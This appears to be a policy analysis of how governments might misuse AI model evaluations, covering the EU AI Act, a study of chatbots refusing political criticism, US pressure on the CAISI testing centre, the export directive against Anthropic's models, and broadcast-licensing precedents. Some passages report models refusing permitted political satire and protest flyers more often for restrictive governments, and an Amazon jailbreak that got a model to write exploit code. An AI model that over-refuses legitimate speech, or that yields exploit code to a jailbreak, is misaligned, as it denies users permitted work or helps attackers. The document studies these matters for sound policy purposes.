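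The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, though it does not list forbidden opinions. The definition covers foreseeable "negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". An explanatory recital, which does not create duties, mentions democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A future Commission could argue that a model's political answers harm society and then use its powers to demand changes.

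That is harder because the risk must be both specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale, so an offensive answer alone should not qualify. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 also lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to political speech, but the code defines it by the method used, such as deception or personalized targeting of large populations, not by the opinion promoted.

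A Dutch case shows that a regulator can examine political output without taking a side. Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority compared the voting advice of four chatbots with that of established online voting guides. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, often regardless of the voter's views. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged providers to stop their chatbots from giving it. It did not fine anyone or order a model off the market.

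The complaint was that the advice did not match the voters, and it applied equally to errors that favored the right and the left. Some discretion remained, because the authority treated the established guides as the correct answer, and their designers had made their own choices about which issues to include.

Britain tried to keep its evaluators from judging models' opinions. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. The government stated this policy in a press release, and Parliament has not written it into law, so a later minister could reverse it with another press release.

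### What models refuse to write about governments

Governments can also influence a model's political output without a finding from an evaluation body. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for evidence of such influence. Meta created the board to review its content decisions and funds it through an independent trust. The board can issue decisions on individual posts that Meta must follow, but it has no authority over AI companies.

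In March 2026, the board sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a government or leader, and two asked for material that justified or satirized violence. The board repeated each request five times for four targets in each of ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The board queried the models from Australia, where all of this criticism is legal, and collected 13,524 responses.

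The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the others. After the board adjusted for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. For both groups, the models refused 41 percent of the opinion requests and more than 90 percent of the violent requests.

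Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to produce a flyer against Xi Jinping in all five attempts, and sometimes claimed that it did not make such material about any political leader. It produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticize the Thai king.

The board could not determine why the models behaved this way. Developers might have given in to government pressure, but the models might also have learned the pattern from their training data or from training meant to make them cautious. Taiwan complicates the explanation based on speech laws, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the critical requests about Taiwan but only 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places.

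The study has other limits. The board used a small set of prompts, all in English, and reached the models through cloud services instead of the apps that most people use. It counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal. Some of its figures for individual models also conflict. For example, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the critical requests according to the text, but 25 percent of those about Taiwan according to a table. The overall comparison is therefore more reliable than a ranking of the companies.

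An evaluator who regarded protest material as dangerous would count Claude's refusals as good safeguards, while the board counted them as a threat to free expression. An honest report would give the refusal rates and describe the requests the models refused, so readers could apply their own standard.

### Would the finding change for the opposite side?

Evaluators have to read what a model writes to measure dangers such as instructions for growing a pathogen or code for a cyberattack. A ban on judging content would be the simplest way to keep opinions out of safety findings, but it would also prevent these measurements.

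A narrower test that separates many of the cases is whether the finding would change if the output took the opposite political side and everything else about it stayed the same. If it would, the finding depends on viewpoint. Working instructions for a pathogen are equally dangerous whether the person asking is a communist or a fascist, so that finding passes the test. An answer that urges independence for Taiwan could fail China's assessment as separatism, while one that urges unification would not, so that finding depends on viewpoint.

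The American order is only partly even-handed. One of its examples is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. That model would violate a rule against unequal treatment, as would one with the opposite preference. But the order also defines DEI to include "concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias, and names no dogma from the political right. An agency that penalized a model for volunteering that systemic racism exists, but ignored one that volunteered the opposite, would be judging by viewpoint. GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" favors neither side, so whether it is applied evenly depends on the test items that officials write.

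An invented example about election deception shows how an evaluator could use the question. An agency asks a model for 100 messages that give voters a false polling date, 50 aimed at supporters of each of two parties. The model writes 30 of the messages aimed at one party's supporters and 10 of those aimed at the other's. The threshold for rating a model dangerous is writing 25 percent of the messages requested. The model would fail with 60 percent if the agency tested only the first group, and pass with 20 percent if it tested only the second. The full test gives 40 percent, so the agency can truthfully report a danger to voters in general. It should report the partisan gap as a separate finding.

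False polling dates are easy to judge because anyone can check them. Claims that an election was stolen, or that a voting law was designed to suppress votes, are harder because they combine checkable facts with disputed judgments about motives. Evaluators can more easily defend testing whether a model will invent a court ruling or a vote count than grading its conclusion about such claims.

Mass persuasion is harder still, because persuading voters is a normal part of politics. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK institute and several universities, studied it without deciding which opinions were good. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how far people moved toward whichever position the model argued for. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by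 as much as 51 percent, and methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Both results could matter to a regulator, and neither depends on which side the model took. A government would still have to decide how much persuasion is too much, and it might be tempted to set that limit just after its opponents had used the technology well.

The opposite-side question can also give a false alarm. Some political positions have more evidence behind them than others, so reversing a true statement often produces a false one. A test of accuracy should give different marks to the claims that humans are warming the climate and that they are not, even though the two claims tend to come from different political camps. The evaluator has to compare cases that match in accuracy and potential harm and differ only in political side, and for some subjects no such cases exist.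 In a country with many parties, as in the Dutch case, no party has a single opposite, so the evaluator needs to compare all of the parties.

Matched requests also do not always carry the same risk. A protest flyer could lead to prison in Thailand but would be harmless in Chile, so a developer could defend some of the differences the Oversight Board found as protection for users. That defense is weaker for a user in Australia. A gap between two matched requests is a reason to ask the evaluator or developer for an explanation, but it does not prove a political motive.

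Asking the question also wouldn't reveal selective testing, since an agency could write a balanced test and run it only on a company whose owner had criticized the president.

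## What political pressure on AI testing has been reported in the United States?

In 2026, according to press reports, the Trump administration removed a director of the government's AI testing center within days, told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, and asked its staff to report informally to the White House. In June, the Commerce Department also issued the directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Critics suspect political motives in both cases. The administration has given security or management reasons for some of these actions and no reason for others, and many details come from unnamed sources.

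### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then called CAISI. It soon replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The department said it was still bringing Burns on board when it decided to choose someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

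*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports instead that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, a move attributed partly to its antipathy toward Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a similar report in The Hill. That motive is plausible because the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

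There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a director who had just left Anthropic would have had to oversee tests of Anthropic's models and those of its rivals. But the department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it made the choice, and its public statement did not mention a conflict of interest.

Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, when the department confirmed it to Axios without giving a reason (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House had recently announced a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and had not named CAISI among the agencies involved, so Fall may have been frustrated by the center's shrinking role. Nobody has shown that officials forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

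### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

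The security reason does not justify withholding every report. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but CAISI could remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and steers American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

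Rivalry between offices may also explain the pause. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may have been part of a dispute over which office would judge models, rather than a move aimed at a particular company.

After the order, CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint study with UK AISI six days later. The joint study, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the text describes them only as a group and doesn't name the companies that made them.

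Publishing results for Chinese models while withholding those for American ones would spare American companies embarrassment. But Trump's AI Action Plan had already directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the July reports do not show what CAISI would have published without the order.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify both directors' departures and the blocked reports by 1 September, and also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. Transformer reported that in May the department had removed a web page section on agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

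Propaganda scores are findings about viewpoint, so leaving them out of a security report can improve it. Omitting them would be suppression if CAISI had measured the propaganda and officials had told it to hide the result, but Khanna gave no evidence that this happened.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a story in The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross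 to help manage the center.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that staff at the US center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. Critics fear that the center's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", according to the story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned.

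Other people were more hopeful, saying that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money, since it has little of either. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a federal loan the center can draw on, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

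The June dispute over Anthropic supports the hopeful view. CAISI seems to have tested the company's model days before the model went offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. An office with good evidence can do little to prevent a bad decision if it has no access to decision-makers. Britain also shows that evaluators can be close to government and still report problems. The British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several vulnerabilities the institute found and none from CAISI.

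The center also had little formal independence before the new arrangement. No law sets out its current responsibilities, and White House officials were reportedly able to remove its director and pause its reports while it was still firmly inside the Commerce Department. The new arrangement makes it easier for those officials to see results early and influence how staff describe them. If it stays informal, it may also leave fewer written instructions for Congress or a court to examine.

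Of the four forms of misuse, these events best fit suppressing a true finding, but nobody has identified a result that officials withheld or changed to avoid embarrassment. Removing Burns over past work at Anthropic would be political pressure on the center, though it involved no judgment about a model. It could still affect later judgments, since a new director might hesitate to sign a report that favored Anthropic. There is no public evidence that officials used the center to penalize a model for its opinions or to clear a dangerous model.

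### The June directive

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic took 18 days from start to finish:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.
- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards.
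- **12 June:** Anthropic received Lutnick's directive at 5:21 pm and disabled both models worldwide.
- **26 June:** Lutnick let a list of approved organizations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a license before the company could send the models anywhere abroad or give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States.

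Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can also require a license if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also told companies that remote use of software is not an export.

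*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick raised the concern that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models or obtain them from someone else, according to Freifeld, who reported for Reuters from a copy of the letter. But he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reviewed and disputed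 a report that it believed was the basis of the directive.

#### The jailbreak and the new safeguard

At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

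Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model writes. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

So the public learned of the government's test result from the company under scrutiny, while CAISI was supposed to have paused its reports. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the center thought well of the safeguards in place when the department acted. Other officials could still have believed that even a narrow jailbreak was too dangerous in a model so good at hacking, but they have not published an assessment that explains this.

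### The case for a security motive

There were grounds for concern. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mayer Brown questions the directive's legal reach but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence. The warning came from a company that sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, rather than from the government.

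According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls some weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign entity access to Mythos. The White House linked that entity to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended the access without needing a threat.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic took Amazon's warning seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first refused to do anything, while the source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, they tried a milder measure before imposing the controls. An export license may then have been the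 only tool they could use quickly, since no law gives the government a general power to stop a model's release.

The government's later conduct also fits a security motive. Two weeks after the directive, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company restricted. It also lifted the controls after less than three weeks, which would be odd if officials simply wanted to ruin Anthropic. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators criticized the process but accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

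### The case for arbitrariness

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test it. By this account, the department reversed the government's decision after three days because of a weakness Anthropic had warned about at launch, when it said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

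The department's account of its own assessment is also incomplete. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for CAISI, which Transformer describes as only peripherally involved. He also acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

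The worldwide license requirement did not fit the stated danger well. It was aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence, but it also barred Canadian customers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, American criminals could still have used the jailbreak. And if other models could produce the same exploit, as Anthropic claims, foreign intelligence services could have used those models instead.

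Officials' remarks are the strongest reason to suspect hostility. One told Axios that "everybody" had called Anthropic a "bad actor" and that the company had "screwed" the people who gave it another chance. Axios also reported that the administration was annoyed when Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the company might simply need to change its attitude.

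An official may properly consider how quickly a company responds to a security warning, because delays leave users exposed for longer, but an outside expert's party allegiance does not affect that risk. The White House denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and the anonymous remarks do not establish why Lutnick signed the letter.

Personal ambition and rivalry may also have mattered. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Bessent and Cairncross clashing over the response to AI, and reported that the directive had restored Lutnick's standing after a period out of favor. An official can act forcefully to impress the president without caring much which company suffers. That would be a bad reason for a safety decision, but it is a different motive from wanting to punish Anthropic.

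### How the directive compares with the four forms of misuse

The most plausible charge is that the letter was meant to punish Anthropic, since it applied only to that company and some officials were openly resentful. The restriction on OpenAI and the quick withdrawal weaken that charge but don't disprove it. OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic faced legal penalties, and 18 days offline can be a serious punishment for a company preparing to sell shares.

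There is little sign that officials were punishing Anthropic for the opinions in Fable 5's answers. Bove reported that Lutnick wanted to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could suggest otherwise. But the fuller quotation in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* refers to "alignment across the US Government", which more naturally means agreement among agencies.

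Because the department said nothing about its evidence, the public could not compare Amazon's report with CAISI's tests, although the directive did not suppress a known finding. Officials may also have cleared Fable 5 too soon if the jailbreak was as dangerous as they believed. The new classifier targeted one technique. Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power may help with future models, but they do not protect Fable 5 against a different jailbreak.

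### Motive and process

No one has made public a message telling staff to find a reason to act against Anthropic, which might be direct proof of a bad motive. There is also no public record showing that officials had found the same weakness in a favored company's model and ignored it, which would be strong indirect proof.

The weakness of the process is much better documented, partly by the officials involved. Lutnick acted through a private letter without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These actions are consistent with either honest haste or retaliation. The lack of proof of a bad motive does little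 to clear the administration, because the process produced almost no public evidence that could have revealed one.

The decisions about the testing center could also have had either proper or improper motives. "A different direction" could describe a sound decision about Burns's qualifications or a grudge against Burns's former employer. A general pause on publication could be meant to protect secrets or to hide an inconvenient result.

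On 18 June, while the models were still restricted, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for much of the missing evidence. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) asks who had tested the models, when officials had first raised the concern with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix it. It also asks whether the department had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard. That answer could show whether officials had treated Anthropic differently from a rival whose model posed the same risk. In August the five senators were still asking how the administration would treat developers with comparable models consistently, and how a company could appeal.

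## What happened when broadcast regulators could judge content?

Government testing of AI models is about three years old, so there is little evidence of how well its safeguards withstand political pressure. Broadcast regulators have judged what stations air for almost a century. They have worked under a legal ban on censorship, court supervision and rules on party balance, but officials have still used licenses against their critics.

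### Why broadcasters need licenses

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so since 1927 a federal commission has decided who may use each frequency in the United States. Today the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gives stations this access for free, through licenses that usually last eight years. According to the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in the ABC television network's lawsuit against the agency, the commission must renew a license if the station has served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", has committed no serious violations of the law or the FCC's rules, and has no pattern of lesser ones.

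The conditions about violations are fairly definite, but the public interest condition is vague. The FCC has relied on it to require equal airtime for political candidates and to forbid employment discrimination, hoaxes and deliberate distortion of the news. A chairman could also stretch it to cover a talk-show host's jokes.

*Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, a paper from the free-market think tank CEI, quotes Section 326 of the Communications Act, which denies the FCC "the power of censorship" and forbids any condition that interferes with free speech over the air. Officials must therefore judge a station's service to the public without censoring its programs, but the act does not explain where judging service ends and censorship begins.

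### The Fairness Doctrine under Kennedy and Nixon

In 1949 the FCC announced that stations had to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a fair hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this Fairness Doctrine in 1969, largely because frequencies were scarce. The doctrine favored neither party, but politicians could choose which stations to complain about.

In 1963 conservative radio programs were attacking President Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, and a committee friendly to the White House demanded free time to reply. Bill Ruder, an assistant commerce secretary under Kennedy, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found such programs too expensive to carry. The journalist Fred Friendly quoted him in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). The Democratic National Committee continued the campaign during the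 1964 election. Friendly reported that about 1,000 letters to stations led to nearly 1,700 hours of free airtime. A small station could lose more money fighting a complaint than it earned from the program, so the strategy could work without the FCC revoking a license.

License renewals gave President Nixon a different opportunity. Licenses then lasted three years, and a rival group could apply for a station's frequency at each renewal. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, a White House tape recorded Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for the paper and noting that it had television licenses to renew. Around the new year, rival groups that included Nixon supporters filed four challenges against the Post's stations in Miami and Jacksonville, Florida.

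Nobody has proved that the White House organized the challenges. The Post kept both stations and continued reporting on Watergate, but a poorer company might have dropped the story. The Post's publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in *Personal History* (1997) that the defense cost more than a million dollars and that the company's share price fell by more than half, partly because of the challenges.

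The FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, having concluded that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects at all.

### The news distortion policy

The related news distortion policy survived. It forbids a station to deliberately mislead its audience about a significant event. TechFreedom's *News Distortion Petition for Special Relief* (2025) traces the policy to the same 1949 report and describes it as a corollary of the Fairness Doctrine, because both required officials to assess whether news was objective.

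The FCC made such complaints hard to win. A complainant needs "extrinsic evidence", which is evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a manager's written instructions, outtakes or proof of a bribe. A false or slanted story is not enough. In a 1969 decision about the CBS documentary *Hunger in America*, the FCC said it was "not the national arbiter of the truth" (quoted by the press-freedom group RCFP, 2025). The evidence must also implicate the station's owners, top managers or news managers, according to the FCC policy quoted in *Serafyn v. FCC* (1998), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for most licensing disputes.

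These requirements confine discretion in Davis's sense, since an official who dislikes a program cannot treat the program itself as proof. But the FCC has not always kept them separate from the looser rules on balance. *Regulation of Broadcast News*, a law review article written while the Fairness Doctrine was in force, describes the line between complaints of imbalance and complaints of distortion as blurred. According to RCFP, the court in *Serafyn* also held that a complainant need only raise a substantial question of distortion to get a hearing, so an agency can investigate on much less evidence than it needs to punish.

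#### Complaints against CBS and Fox

The law professor Stuart Benjamin told Duke Law (2025) that the FCC had not invoked the policy for more than 30 years when its chairman, Brendan Carr, proposed reviving it. One target was CBS, which had aired different parts of the same answer from Kamala Harris on two programs during the 2024 presidential campaign. In the last days of the Biden administration, FCC staff dismissed a complaint about the editing. Carr reinstated it within a week, along with complaints against ABC and NBC.

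Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, examined the unedited footage and found only ordinary editing. NAB (2025), the broadcasters' trade association, objected that the complaint contained no evidence of deliberate misrepresentation or of management's involvement. The FCC still had leverage, because CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the commission's permission to merge with Skydance. In July 2025 it approved the merger without ruling on the complaint, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

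Carr did not reinstate a fourth challenge that staff had rejected at the same time. It opposed the license of Fox's Philadelphia station, based on a court's finding that Fox News had aired false claims about the 2020 election. This case differs legally from the others because Fox News is a cable channel and needs no broadcast license. But the challengers still have no decision from the full commission. In November 2026 the FCC asked the D.C. Circuit not to force it to review the challenge, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

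Former FCC officials from both parties asked the agency in November 2025 to repeal the distortion policy, which remains in force. Staff dismissed the request in June 2026 in an unpublished letter. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, complained about this in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal of Petition* (2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit declined to make the FCC act because the petitioners had other ways to seek relief, according to Radio Ink's *DC Circuit Won’t Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy*.

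### The early review of ABC's licenses

In the largest recent dispute, the FCC's Media Bureau ordered all eight ABC-owned stations on 28 April 2026 to apply for license renewal within a month. The dispute did not formally concern distortion. Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) notes that the order came a day after President Trump told ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over comments about the president and first lady. ABC had briefly suspended Kimmel the previous September, hours after Carr threatened the network over Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

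#### The FCC's reasons

In its brief, the FCC attributed the order to an investigation into whether Disney, ABC's parent, had discriminated by race or sex in its diversity programs. Carr had told Disney about that investigation in March 2025, more than a year before the order. Staff found Disney's answers incomplete. An FCC rule allows an early renewal application when the agency considers it "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". Courts have also held that a station can lose its license for intentional employment discrimination.

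The brief also said that Carr had not made up his mind and that the stations could stay on the air throughout the review and any appeal. In July, Carr defended the agency's conduct more broadly, arguing that broadcasters owe the public something in return for their free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

The discrimination inquiry may have been genuine, but it does not explain the review very well. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century, and had never done so for all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). Only on 15 May, 17 days after the order, did staff send Disney their eleven-page explanation of what was wrong with its answers. Carr also raised a matter unrelated to discrimination in hiring. When ABC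 declined to broadcast a speech by Trump in July, he suggested that this could count against renewal, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026).

#### The ruling

Disney sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction, which halts the FCC's review of ABC's licenses while the case continues. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove unconstitutional retaliation and wrote that this was "not a close case", according to Commander (2026) in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*.

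Judge AliKhan relied heavily on public statements. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the FCC to take ABC's licenses, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's words as "marching orders". She also found that Disney had responded to every question in the diversity investigation, which contradicts the FCC's main reason for the review.

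ABC had changed its programs by then. Its lawyers told the court that the network had put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and had streamed Trump's July speech only because of the pressure. The talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the 2026 elections. The FCC had also been trying to make the show give rival candidates equal time, even though the agency had exempted it as a news program in 2002.

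*FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal. A higher court could disagree about the evidence or accept the FCC's argument that only an appeals court may review its licensing decisions.

### Ofcom and GB News

Britain regulates broadcast opinion more openly than the United States does. Under the Broadcasting Code, every licensed broadcaster must present news with "due impartiality", which means impartiality suited to the subject and the type of program. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the code and can fine a broadcaster or revoke its license.

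Ministers have no part in Ofcom's decisions about whether a program broke the code. Ofcom publishes its breach decisions with reasons, and fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its work. But ministers appoint its chair. In 2021 an interview panel judged Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor whom the government favored, unsuitable for the post. Ministers restarted the competition so that he could apply again, but he later withdrew.

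The High Court reviewed Ofcom's reasoning in a case about GB News, a channel that hires politicians to host its shows. In 2024 Ofcom ruled that two episodes of a program hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative member of Parliament, had broken the code. Ofcom said politicians had acted as newsreaders or reporters in sequences that were clearly news, according to the BBC's *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*.

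Ofcom's code barred politicians from presenting "news programmes" but allowed them to host current-affairs programs. Ofcom applied the stricter rule to news sequences within current-affairs programs. In February 2025 the judge, Collins Rice, held that a program could not be both kinds at once and quashed both of Ofcom's decisions against GB News (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court overturns Ofcom’s decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*). The court also found that GB News could not reasonably have foreseen how Ofcom would read the rule, according to CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review*.

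Ofcom (2025) accepted the judgment, withdrew three other decisions against the channel and announced a consultation on changing the code. *High Court quashes Ofcom's decisions against GB News*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interprets the case as a warning to regulators not to make new law by reinterpreting their own standards.

GB News could challenge Ofcom by showing that a published decision did not match a published rule, without having to show that anyone at Ofcom disliked its politics. This kind of challenge protects a company against honest mistakes as well as hostile ones, but only if the rule is precise enough for a judge to see the mismatch. An American broadcaster would have much more trouble proving that a regulator had misread "the public interest".

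### Hungary and Klubrádió

Precise rules can also help an official who wants to silence a critic. Klubrádió, a Budapest radio station that often criticized Viktor Orbán's government, had a seven-year contract for its frequency that was due to end in 2021 and could be renewed for five more years. Hungary's Media Council refused to renew the contract in September 2020.

The stated reasons for refusing to renew Klubrádió's license were technical. *Rejection of Klubrádió's frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful* (Sorbán, 2026) reports that the station had made an unauthorized network connection in 2014 and had failed several times in 2016 to file monthly reports on its programming quotas. It had already paid fines for these infractions, but Hungarian law automatically barred renewal for any station with repeated infringements, however small.

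Klubrádió then competed for its old frequency in a public tender. The council rejected its bid because of errors in the programming schedule and because its debts had exceeded its assets for five years. The tender documents had not mentioned any requirement about assets.

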